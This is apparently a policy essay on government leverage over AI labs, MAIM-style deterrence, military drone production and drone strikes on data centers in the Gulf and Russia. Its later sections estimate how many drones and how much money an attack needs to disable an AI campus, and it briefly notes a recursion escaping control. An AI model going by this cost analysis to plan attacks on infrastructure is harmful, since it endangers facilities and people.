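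A government depends more on a laboratory that can do something the others can't. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding flaws in software. According to news reports cited by Judge Lin, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, deployed Mythos that month while one of the two designations was still in force. Michael called the model "a separate national security moment". The government could do without Claude in its war plans, but it still wanted the best hacking tool available. Superintelligence would create a much stronger dependence, with one supplier and no substitute, so the "many other vendors" of 2026 offer little reassurance about what a government would do then.

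The dispute does not support the last step. In the court record, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to change its contract terms, with no sign that it asked for a model trained differently. The appeals court's reasoning does touch on training, however. According to another law firm's account, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges found it sufficient that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory push updates. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority concluded that Claude's training method could itself constrain operations.

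On that reasoning, a laboratory that trains its model to refuse certain tasks could become a supply chain risk because of the training. The Pentagon could then influence training by threatening exclusion, without giving an order. There is no public sign that it has tried this. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling may let the government use a tool meant for hostile suppliers against domestic companies whose restrictions get in its way. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic similarly argues in its rehearing petition that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

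### Tools short of ownership

A government can control a laboratory without buying it. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept certain contracts and fill them ahead of other orders. Officials could use it to steer chips toward a favored project. In 2023 President Biden also used it to make developers report their largest training runs, a requirement that Trump revoked in 2025. Whether the act could force a company to retrain a model is untested. In Anthropic's case, the restrictions Hegseth objected to were in the contract, so he would only have needed to compel delivery of the existing model without them.

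Exclusion from procurement can hurt a company much more than losing a contract. Hegseth's announcement threatened Anthropic's sales to every company that also sells to the military, and Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. The Pentagon's own purchases from Anthropic were far smaller. Judge Lin's injunction against the wider ban therefore matters more to a laboratory's independence than the appeals ruling against Anthropic.

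Security clearances are a slower way for the government to gain influence over a laboratory. A laboratory that wants classified work needs cleared people and buildings, and Anthropic's top secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting. The government could use the vetting to demand tighter security or to decide which employees may work on a sensitive model.

Land and electricity may give the government the most influence over training itself, since the largest training runs need sites with huge supplies of power. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for private AI data centers. As a landlord that also issues permits, the government could set conditions about security or whose work gets priority. That would give it a say in how a company uses its chips, though outsiders might know only about the lease.

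### What armies get from buying

An army usually needs only a finished model that works, and the court record describes an ordinary purchase. Anthropic delivers a model that does not change after delivery. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it, and send the company feedback. Competition makes buying easier still. OpenAI reached a deal on February 27, the day the Pentagon cut Anthropic off.

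The money also gives laboratories little reason to let the Pentagon shape their models. Anthropic's Pentagon award of July 2025 was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. In *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, Reuters, citing one source, reported in August 2026 that the company's sales were running at more than $65 billion a year, about 650 times as much. This comparison leaves out sales through contractors such as Palantir, which would have to be many times larger than the award to change this conclusion. In November, with the designation still in force, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on the Nasdaq exchange, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

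A company that rich can refuse a customer, but it is harder to refuse a government that can also frighten away the company's other customers. The revenue comparison does not measure that power. It is also a poor guide to a crisis, because officials who believed a rival was about to build superintelligence would not care what share of the company's income came from defense.

### What Washington has set up

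The best-known proposal for a state project came from that kind of fear. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which can only advise Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at all cognitive tasks. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies and give their supplies national priority. Private companies would still do the work, but the government would in effect be directing frontier training.

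The US government already runs an AI program, the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order put the Energy Department in charge of connecting federal supercomputers and scientific data to train scientific models and build AI agents that test hypotheses. It compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The government directs the training of these models, which are for fields such as fusion and biotechnology, but it does not decide how OpenAI or Google trains its next general model.

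The bodies of autumn 2026 have more alarming names than earlier ones but less to do with training AI models. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described its commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Anthropic signed four days after the appeals court upheld its exclusion from Pentagon contracts.

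On October 4 Trump named the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a Super Intelligence Force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) listed Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force would consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, and consumer and religious groups. Clayton's job includes drawing up "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*. None of these published tasks involves directing a training run.

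The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists six functions, from coordinating prosecutions to advising on legislation, none of which concerns how companies train models. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying that development "will continue to be powered by American innovators". It also explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's replacement for the ordinary term "artificial intelligence". The names are therefore not evidence that Washington is running a superintelligence project, though a foreign analyst could easily take them that way.

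### Military-civil fusion in China

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of removing barriers between the civilian economy and the armed forces so that each can use the other's technology. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the 2010s, and in 2017 he became head of a new Communist Party commission to oversee it. The policy works through channels including procurement, joint research and investment funds. It gives the army access to what Chinese companies develop, but it does not by itself put the army in charge of what DeepSeek or Alibaba trains.

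The clearest reported case of Chinese officials influencing frontier training had an industrial motive. In *DeepSeek's next AI model delayed by attempt to use Chinese chips* (2025), the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's after releasing its R1 model, and that training problems with those chips delayed the next model. This suggests that the Chinese state can intervene in training when it wants to. A Chinese company in Anthropic's position would also be much less likely to defeat the government in court. But there is little public evidence that the Chinese state has decided to use its power over laboratories to pursue superintelligence. American officials who treat every Chinese laboratory as a state project are judging by what Beijing could do, and Chinese officials could judge Washington the same way on the basis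 of Hegseth's ultimatum.

### Why a state-run project would alarm rivals more

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose a superintelligence Manhattan Project because they think China would move to prevent it. They imagine a more drastic version than the commission described, in which Washington uses the Defense Production Act to channel chips into a desert compound and tries to win a strategic monopoly. Satellites would easily find the site, missiles could reach it, and a large fraction of its top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. They argue that the plan assumes rivals would accept either permanent inferiority or the risk that the project kills everyone.

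Their paper maps the possible outcomes as a tree, which branches on whether the project outpaces China, whether rivals sabotage it first, whether the United States keeps control of an intelligence recursion, and whether the recursion yields superintelligence or a superweapon. In their example, the project gets ahead without being sabotaged, and the recursion stays under control but produces neither. The balance of power hardly changes, yet Beijing condemns the attempt as a severe escalation. The paper describes extreme escalation as the typical outcome and omnicide, the death of humanity, as the worst.

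In that branch, the project achieves very little, so Beijing is reacting to what Washington tried to do. If a private company had made the same failed attempt for commercial reasons, Beijing would have had less to condemn. State direction therefore adds to the danger, even with the same researchers and chips, because it gives their work a national aim. It isn't the only source of danger, since the paper describes several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" as already underway, and a recursion that escapes control threatens China whoever started it.

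"Typical" also seems too strong. Delaney roughly estimates a 42% chance that China comes to fear disempowerment and then acts to delay American AI by six months or more, and about a 17% chance that it does so and the United States refuses to back down. Those estimates concern an American lead in general, and an openly declared state bid would presumably raise them, but they still leave considerable room for outcomes short of extreme escalation.

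State control has one advantage for deterrence. A threat of sabotage works best when the government that receives it can stop the project, and a government that only buys models may have no quick legal way to halt a private training run. Powers over chips, sites and electricity could let it do so, but they would also let it take over the project, and a rival could not be sure which the government intended.

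## Do mass-produced AI drones upset the balance between great powers?

Among the AI weapons that states are buying, drones are the easiest for outsiders to track, because governments announce their orders, satellites photograph the factories, and enemies recover the wreckage. Cheap attack drones should therefore be the AI weapon most likely to coexist with MAIM, and the production record up to November 2026 mostly supports this. The strongest evidence against it is Ukraine's attack of June 1, 2025, which used 117 small drones against the bombers that carry some of Russia's nuclear weapons.

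### The American program

The United States came late to mass-producing drones. Its main effort is the Drone Dominance Program, which has $1.1 billion over two years to buy cheap one-way attack drones and build up an American industry to make them. Many are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot steers by live video. In each of the program's four phases, military operators fly companies' drones in a competition called a Gauntlet, and the Pentagon orders from the best performers. In a June 2026 release carried by Alaska Native News, the Pentagon said it wanted to raise production from 30,000 drones to 150,000 per phase and cut the price from $5,000 to about $3,000 each.

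The first phase went more slowly than planned. The Pentagon wanted 30,000 drones, but in early June Tech Times (2026) reported orders for only 20,000, because one of the eleven winners still had no contract. About two weeks later the department said it had ordered all 30,000. Both may be right if the last contract came through in between. The two accounts agree on deliveries, which were small. Neros, which builds in California, had shipped its full order of 2,400, and nine other companies had shipped about 560 combined.

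Early plans for the whole program called for about 300,000 drones, but the department now promises more than 200,000 by 2027. The budget may explain the change. With $1.1 billion, the department could spend an average of $5,500 each on 200,000 drones, but less than $3,700 each on 300,000. The falling price may also not include explosives. For the second phase, Tech Times reported price caps of $4,500 for a long-range drone and $3,500 for a close-quarters one, and a price of $3,250 for munitions.

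After the second Gauntlet, the Pentagon said in September that it would buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 kilometers, while only 24% of drones in the first trial reached 10. The third and fourth Gauntlets should each start about six months after the previous one. The largest orders would then come in the second half of 2027, leaving little time to field more than 200,000 drones by the end of that year.

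The Pentagon buys larger drones separately. In November 2026 it announced that it had sent over 25,000 systems to Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, for about $782 million. Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) reports that more than 24,000 of these were counter-drone systems, which stop other forces' drones, about 1,300 were one-way attack drones, and about 100 were uncrewed boats and submarines.

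### Ukraine, Russia and China

These numbers are tiny compared with production in the countries at war. Volodymyr Zelensky said in July that Ukraine makes 10 million drones a year and wants to make 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Ten million a year is about 27,000 a day, so the first American order equals a little more than one day of Ukrainian output.

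Zelensky has a reason to quote a big number, since he wants foreign partners to pay for the expansion, but other figures are also high. In UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026), Yegor Firsov, a former member of parliament who now serves in the army, put 2026 output at 8 to 9 million FPV drones alone. In October the defense ministry reported that deliveries had risen almost 3.7 times over the same period of 2025. This figure measures what the ministry's procurement agency received, although Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) treated it as growth in production. UA.News' *The Ukrainian Ministry of Defense has increased its drone purchases by 300%* (2026) makes clear that it covers only FPV drones.

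Russia is the other mass producer. Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov said in June that Russian companies could make more than 15,000 FPV drones a day, according to Ведомости's *Поставки вооружения и техники с начала спецоперации возросли в пять раз* (2026). At that rate, factories running every day would make about 5.5 million a year, though he was describing capacity, not actual output. In July, a deputy defense minister claimed that the army was receiving more than twice as many drones as in 2025, according to Sputnik's *Supply of Drones to Russian Army More Than Doubled Compared to 2025* (2026).

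Russia's long-range drones matter more for the balance between great powers. The best known is the Geran, developed from the Iranian Shahed. LB.ua's *Проблема швидкості комплектуючі з Китаю та підземні цехи* (2026) cites a Ukrainian military intelligence estimate from August of about 3,000 jet-powered Gerans a month and 2,800 with piston engines. The jet-powered models, Geran-4 and Geran-5, have ranges of 850 and 950 kilometers and warheads of roughly 50 and 90 kilograms.

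Other estimates differ moderately. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled* gives 2,000 jets a month. RMF24's *Rosjanie będą mieli czym strzelać. Nowe doniesienia o pokaźnych zapasach* (2026) reports a Ukrainian intelligence forecast of about 100,000 drones for 2026, including decoys that distract defenders from the real ones. Forecasts of future output are much less reliable. In January Ukraine's commander in chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said Russia planned to make 1,000 drones a day (Литвин, 2026, *РФ планує випускати 1000 безпілотників на добу*). In September an analyst who tracks Russian factories with satellite images told LB.ua that Russia was unlikely to pass 200 strike drones a day by the end of the year.

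China publishes no comparable figures. The most widely cited number comes from reports in late 2024 that Poly Technologies, a state-owned company, had a government order for nearly a million one-way attack drones, due by 2026. Beijing has not confirmed the order. China's role in the supply chain is much better documented. Tech Times puts its share at about 90% of the rare-earth magnets used in drone motors and 99% of drone batteries. The Pentagon gave companies in the Drone Dominance Program until August 2026 to remove Chinese motors and batteries or face disqualification.

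Russia has the same weakness, and LB.ua reports that most components in its jet drones are Chinese. Western parts also get through. Ukrainian intelligence found nearly 100 foreign components in a Geran-4 that came down near Kyiv in August. Of the 12 with date codes, seven dated from 2026, and some of those came from American and European manufacturers, according to HuffPost Greece's *Ουκρανία* (2026). China could therefore restrict supplies to both the United States and its partner Russia, and in a long war over Taiwan the United States would have to build drones without the world's main supplier. This supports the MAIM proposal's call for secure supply chains. It also makes 2026 output a poor guide to who would have more drones after six months of fighting.

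### What the AI on a drone does

The AI in the Pentagon's new "AI-enabled" drones usually has the narrow job of keeping the drone on target when jamming cuts the radio link. A pilot flies toward a vehicle and marks it on the screen. Software then finds the same shape in each new camera frame and steers toward it, so the drone can finish the attack without the pilot. The Geran-4 has a related system for long-range strikes. LB.ua reports that its seeker can recognize and follow ground targets by itself in the last part of the flight.

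AI is only one way to protect drones from jamming. A person flew the drone that won the first Gauntlet through a fiber-optic cable, although the program advertises AI. The drone scored 99.3 points out of 100, against 87.5 for the runner-up. The cable, which is up to 20 kilometers long, unwinds behind the drone and carries the pilot's commands and the video, so there is no radio signal to jam.

AI drones need little computing compared with training a frontier model. Ukrainian investigators have found Nvidia Jetson modules, computers about the size of a playing card, in Russian attack drones. A small Jetson module draws around 25 watts, while one Nvidia H100, a chip that laboratories have used to train frontier models, draws up to 700. If all 200,000 of the planned American drones carried such a module and flew at once, their computers would use about 5 megawatts. A cluster of 100,000 H100s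 would use 70 megawatts before cooling, and laboratories now train on clusters at least that large. Power is only a rough measure of computing, but the gap is too wide for that to matter.

The drones also need trained vision software, but training it takes labeled pictures of tanks and aircraft and far fewer chips than training a general model. Swarms, in which drones divide up targets among themselves, take more to train. The Kyiv Independent reports that Britain has signed a deal for Ukrainian battlefield data to develop them. Even so, a government could build a very large drone force without training a frontier model.

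### Why rivals can live with drones

A rival that fears a recursion therefore has no reason to sabotage a drone factory. It may still fear the drones themselves, but the war in Ukraine suggests that having millions of them does not bring dominance when the other side has millions too. Firsov says that Russian assault groups used to have dozens of people and now often have only a few, because drones find and kill larger groups. He thinks the large number of drones helps Ukraine for now by holding Russian troops back. If he is right, cheap drones have mostly helped whoever is defending a line.

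Any advantage in the air has also been brief. Ukraine's interceptor drones, which cost a couple of thousand dollars, hit 90 to 95% of the older, slower Gerans. Against the jet-powered drones the rate is about 60%, according to Jonas Malmgren, the head of a defense investment company, in Dagens PS's *EU halkar efter Ryssland som bygger 3 000 jetdrönare i månaden* (2026). Russia sent 350 jet drones over Ukraine in June and 2,800 in August, and Ukrainian engineers are building several faster interceptors. An advantage that is countered within months is far from the permanent lead that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

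Drones can also be counted roughly. Estimates of Russia's jet drone production range from 2,000 to 3,000 a month, and estimates of its stockpile differ by a similar margin. That is precise enough to tell a large program from a small one. But Ukraine gets these numbers partly by examining wreckage every night. In peacetime, a rival would have to rely on satellites, spies and public contracts, and a factory that makes camera drones for hobbyists could switch to military work without looking much different from outside. China would be the hardest to assess because it dominates the civilian drone market.

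A drone with a 50-kilogram warhead cannot break open a missile silo or find a submarine in the deep ocean. As long as a country relies on silos and submarines to retaliate, drones alone cannot give its rival a strategic monopoly.

### How drones could start a war nobody chose

The case for alarm is that drones could cause accidents and threaten the parts of a nuclear force that sit in the open. Drones cross borders more often than crewed aircraft because they lose their way and because governments take risks with them that they would not take with a pilot. In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and allied aircraft shot down several. NATO shot down another drone over Lithuania in September 2026, Dagens PS reports.

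Neither incident led to fighting between Russia and NATO. People made the decisions, and they had hours or days to find out what had happened and choose a mild response. MAIM's proponents worry about software making such decisions instead. They use the term "flash war" for a conflict that grows out of automated reprisals before anyone can intervene, by analogy with the flash crash of May 6, 2010. American share prices fell about 9% that afternoon and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour, as trading programs reacted to one another.

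A military version of a flash crash might begin with a drone that strays over a border. An automated air defense battery shoots it down. The drone's owner has programmed its own system to treat the loss of an aircraft as an attack, so it strikes the battery. The other side's software detects an attack on its air defenses, which is how many real offensives start, and launches its drones before they can be destroyed on the ground. Each rule could look sensible to the officer who approved it. On the stock market, a five-second halt in one futures contract helped stop the fall. Two armies at war have no equivalent body that can pause the fighting, though crisis hotlines and agreed rules on autonomy might partly serve that purpose.

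For now, automatic retaliation by drones is mostly a future risk. A pilot steers the typical FPV drone, and a Geran flies to an area that a person chose hours earlier. Neither launches a counterattack on its own. The danger depends on how much authority commanders give to software, which production figures don't measure. An army with 10,000 drones and standing orders for automatic counterattack would pose a greater risk of automatic escalation than one with 10 million drones under human pilots.

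The temptation to let machines fire without human approval may be strongest in defensive systems. A crew facing hundreds of incoming drones has seconds to decide, so there is a good argument for letting a machine fire at them. Shooting down a drone that has already crossed the border kills nobody and is easy to explain afterward. Trouble would begin if the same system could also strike the drone's launch site. MAIM's proponents partly accept this division, and think human approval matters less for individual low-level engagements than for severe or escalatory attacks. Their rule works only if someone has decided in advance which attacks count as escalatory, but every step in the chain above seemed minor when people wrote the rules.

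### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian air bases, Operation Spiderweb, is the best available test of what small drones can do to a nuclear power. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, smuggled the drones into Russia and hid them under the roofs of wooden cabins on trucks. Drivers parked the trucks near several air bases, one of them in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. The roofs opened by remote control, and distant operators used Russian mobile phone networks to fly the drones to the parked aircraft. The SBU said the drones could switch to AI and continue along a planned route if they lost the signal, so autonomy was mainly a backup.

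Accounts of the damage differ by a factor of about four. The SBU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, which it described as a third of Russia's strategic cruise missile carriers. American officials estimated that Ukraine had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. Analysts who counted wrecks in commercial satellite images mostly found around a dozen destroyed or badly damaged. Russia admitted that some aircraft had caught fire, and a deputy foreign minister later said it would repair them. The lower estimates are more believable because burned-out bombers on open concrete are easy to see from above, though light damage is hard to confirm. Some aircraft on the Ukrainian list were not nuclear bombers.

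By any of these counts, Russia kept its ability to destroy any country that attacked it. Most of its warheads are on land-based missiles and submarines, which the drones did not hit. It cannot easily replace the bombers it lost, because it no longer builds the Tu-95 or the Tu-22M3, the two types that Ukraine hit.

Russia responded with conventional weapons. On June 4 Vladimir Putin told Donald Trump by phone that he would have to respond to the attack. Two nights later Russia fired 407 drones and 45 missiles at Ukraine, by the Ukrainian air force's count, and called the strike a reply to "terrorist acts". Russia had launched 472 drones the night before Spiderweb, so it is hard to tell how much of the later strike it would have launched anyway. Russia also moved bombers to more distant airfields, and peace talks in Istanbul went ahead the day after the attack. Russia's published nuclear doctrine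 allows a nuclear response to an attack on military facilities if their loss would disrupt its nuclear retaliation, but Moscow did not claim that the attack met this condition.

Ukraine's Spiderweb drone raid on Russian bombers is some evidence, though weaker than it looks, that a nuclear power can lose part of its nuclear force to drones without starting a wider war. Russia was already bombing Ukraine almost every night and had few ways left to escalate with conventional weapons. It was also using the same bombers to fire ordinary cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, so it had reason to see the raid as an attempt to stop those strikes rather than to disarm it. Strategists call this entanglement, meaning that the same forces serve conventional and nuclear functions, so an attack on the conventional force is also an attack on the nuclear force. If Chinese drones came out of shipping containers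 and burned American bombers in peacetime, the president would have no such explanation and would have to wonder whether missiles were on the way. Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy for Ukraine, said after Spiderweb that attacking part of a country's nuclear forces raises the risk because the attacker does not know how the other side will respond.

### What makes a drone force destabilizing

Whether drones upset the balance between great powers depends mostly on what they target. Spiderweb used 117 drones, fewer than Ukraine makes in ten minutes, but caused more alarm about nuclear war than the millions of FPV drones used against infantry. The exposed parts of a nuclear force are bombers on open airfields, early-warning radars and missile launchers on trucks. The launchers survive by hiding, so a swarm that could search a large area for days and follow whatever it found would threaten them even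 if it never fired. A state that bought such a swarm would give its rival a reason to fire early in a crisis, before the rival lost its launchers.

A drone's range is a less useful guide to its strategic threat than it seems. In the Drone Dominance Program, "deep strike" means about 15 kilometers. Ukraine's truck-borne drones flew only a short distance, but they were a strategic weapon because someone had first driven them across a continent. The same method might work against a data center. Longer range does matter between countries that share a land mass. From the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, a Geran-5 could reach Berlin, Warsaw and Copenhagen, and the European Defence Agency doubts that its members will close their gaps in air defense by 2030. The United States and China are so far apart that an observer would learn more about the threat from hidden launch sites abroad than from advertised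 ranges.

Annual production is also a poor measure because how large a single attack can be depends on the attacker's stockpile and launchers. Russia makes about 190 Geran drones a day but has saved them up to launch 600 to 1,000 in a night. A large stockpile is much more alarming within reach of a rival's nuclear forces than spread among infantry squads.

Autonomy becomes dangerous when drones can find targets without a pilot or have permission to strike back without a human decision. If drones can find their own targets, the number of operators no longer limits the size of an attack. Spiderweb needed a person for each drone, but an autonomous version could be ten times as large with the same staff, and would not depend on the victim's phone network. Software that only keeps a drone on a target its pilot has picked poses neither danger.

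By these measures the American program of 2026 is tolerable, because its drones have short ranges and go to ordinary units. Russia's Gerans are closer to being intolerable because they combine long range, large salvos and a seeker that can pick out targets at the end of the flight. The Pentagon plans to set up a separate four-star Autonomous Warfare Command by October 1, 2027. Analysts in Beijing would learn more from which targets it trains against and who has authority to order it to retaliate than from how many drones it has.

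## Could long-range drones disable a rival's AI data centers?

Physical attacks on data centers are near the top of the MAIM escalation ladder, and Hendrycks and colleagues called them "likely unnecessary" because hackers and insiders could sabotage a project more quietly. A year later Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centers in the Gulf, and in October 2026 Ukrainian drones struck sites where a Russian company trains language models. Neither country was trying to stop a superintelligence project, so the strikes do not show that quiet sabotage has failed, but they are the first real evidence of what it takes to disable a data center and how long recovery takes.

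### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS) reported that drones directly hit two of its sites in the United Arab Emirates in the early hours of March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. According to many later reports, Iran also hit a third data center, in Bahrain. But Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) quotes AWS as saying that a drone struck close to one of its facilities there and damaged its infrastructure. AWS owns the facility, so its account is the better guide. That account doesn't establish whether Iran was aiming at the data center that night, though Iran later published lists of American technology companies as targets.

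AWS divides each region into "availability zones", groups of one or more data centers, so that customers can keep running in one zone when another fails. The attack badly impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* reports structural damage, power cuts and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. The Bahrain region lost a second zone in April and went completely offline.

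Early estimates of the damage were too low. In *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Emily Harding called the damage moderate but the disruption extensive. By mid-September AWS had given up on restoring access to its Bahrain region and to one of its zones in the Emirates, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. It was still working on the other two zones, gave no date for restoring any of them, and said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027.

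Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles also hit the Bahrain site later in the war, and that Iranian state media claimed the site had been destroyed. So the long outage there is poor evidence of what cheap drones can do alone. The Emirates are a better test. After six months, AWS had written off one zone there and was still repairing two others.

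These were ordinary cloud regions. Rented servers, file storage and databases failed, which disrupted customers including banks and payment companies. None of the reports mentions anyone training a frontier model there. According to an article by Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars for West Point's Modern War Institute, a rack of conventional servers draws 5 to 15 kilowatts and a rack of AI chips can draw more than 100, so a training cluster needs much heavier power and cooling equipment. A week's outage would delay a laboratory's training run by a week, whereas a bank needs its database back within minutes.

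### Russian supercomputers

Ukraine's attacks hit sites more closely tied to AI training. An Associated Press report carried by Fortune, *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), lists five Russian sites that Ukraine hit in eleven days. Three belonged to Yandex, Russia's largest search company, one to the bank Sberbank and one to the social network VKontakte. Ukraine was retaliating for Russian attacks on its data centers, which had begun in late September.

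Yandex kept its three AI supercomputers at two of the sites, in Sasovo and Vladimir. It had used the two at Sasovo to train models including YandexGPT, Russia's leading language model. After the first strike, Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* left open whether Ukraine had aimed at the data center or at the machine-tool factory whose former premises it occupies. But drones hit three Yandex sites in four days, which makes an accident hard to believe.

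Reports conflict on whether the strikes damaged Yandex's three supercomputers. Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), an article from the outlet T-invariant, concluded after interviews with computing specialists that fire and smoke had probably damaged all three badly. Cleaning them could take months, and replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years because Russia cannot easily buy more. The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reported Yandex's October 26 announcement that all three were unharmed and had been moved to safer places. Neither account is strong evidence, because the specialists inferred the damage from news of the fires and Yandex has customers to reassure. Even by Yandex's account, the machines had been switched off for more than two weeks, with no date for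 their return.

If Yandex is right, drones can ruin a building and leave the valuable contents usable. The owner could then move the chips, at least when there are few of them. The most powerful of the three systems ranked 19th in the world in 2021 and now ranks 101st. Nobody could quickly move a cluster of 100,000 chips, because it needs a new site with as much electricity as a power station produces.

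Sberbank's site in Balakovo was still under construction. According to tv3.lt's *Dronai smogė Rusijos technologijų pasididžiavimui*, it was designed to hold up to 120,000 servers and Russia's largest supercomputer, due to start in 2027. MAIM's proponents envisage attacking AI projects before they are finished, but Ukraine wanted to hurt Russia's economy rather than prevent a superintelligence. Sberbank said that its services ran normally, as one would expect since the building was not yet in use. The effect on the 2027 date is unknown.

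Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, expects the strikes to have almost no effect on the global AI race because Russia was already three to five years behind the United States and China. He thinks Russia's own AI work will probably fall further behind. The strikes therefore test how fragile data centers are, but they are only weak evidence of whether a state could change the outcome of a race by attacking them.

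### The price of an attack

If ten drones must get through to disable a site and air defenses stop 90% of those launched, the attacker must launch 100 on average. In general, if *k* drones must arrive and the defense stops a share *d*, the attacker must launch an average of *k* / (1 − *d*).

There is no good public price for a long-range one-way attack drone, so this example assumes $50,000 each. The target is the first phase of Stargate UAE, a cluster in Abu Dhabi that will cost $30 billion and use a gigawatt of power. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening the project, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight", according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

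| Share of drones the defense stops | Drones needed for ten to arrive | Cost at $50,000 each | Share of a $30 billion campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 25 | $1.25 million | 0.004% |
| 90% | 100 | $5 million | 0.02% |
| 99% | 1,000 | $50 million | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | $500 million | 1.7% |

The top two rows roughly match Ukraine's record against Russia's jet-powered and slower Geran drones. The numbers are averages, so an attacker who sent 100 drones would have only slightly better than even odds of getting ten through. Sending 150 instead would cost just $2.5 million more.

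The weakest assumption in the example is that ten drones would be enough. A gigawatt campus has many buildings, and ten drones with modest warheads would be unlikely to disable all of it. But if they destroyed only 1% of the campus, the owner would still lose $300 million to an attack that cost $5 million. If the drones cost three times as much, the attack would cost $15 million.

The number of drones an attacker can launch at once limits it sooner than cost does. In mid-October Ukraine sent more than 900 drones at Russia in a single night, according to Radio Svoboda, and Russia's largest salvos are about the same size. An attack on the scale of the third row would therefore take every drone that either army can launch at once, and no country has come near the scale of the fourth. A defense that stops 99% of drones would protect a few important sites well, but few countries could afford it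 at hundreds of sites.

### What the price leaves out

Price matters less between the United States and China because they are so far apart. Iran and the Emirates face each other across the Gulf, and Balakovo is 650 to 700 kilometers from Ukraine's border. Shanghai and San Francisco are nearly 10,000 kilometers apart, about ten times the range of Russia's longest-ranged jet drone. Vogt and Kollars think that a location inside the United States or China protects a data center from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". Ukraine's Spiderweb raid shows that distance is not a complete defense, but a raid like that takes months of secret preparation inside the other country and is hard to repeat once the victim starts looking for such preparations.

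A great power would need long-range missiles to hit a rival's data centers from its own territory. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no one can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and maneuver on the way. They may well be right, and missiles costing millions of dollars each would still be cheap beside a $30 billion campus. But the attacker would be firing at the homeland of a nuclear power and risking retaliation. The United States and China mostly lack the inexpensive intermediate option that drones seemed to offer against each other's data centers.

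Even countries with a lot of air defense have uneven coverage. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told the Associated Press that Russia has too little air defense for such a big country. It is still unclear why the defenses near Yandex's sites failed. The war with Iran drained US stocks of Patriot interceptors, which are too expensive to use against drones in any case.

The victims' losses depended most on how much spare capacity they had. On September 23 a Russian strike destroyed a Kyiv data center belonging to the web-hosting company MiroHost, but only about one customer in 20 suffered, Chris Stokel-Walker wrote in Scientific American. MiroHost had reserved servers in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. AWS customers in the Gulf did fairly well for the same reason. Yandex had rehearsed for the loss of one data center but lost three within days, and it could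 not use servers abroad because Russian law requires companies to store data in Russia.

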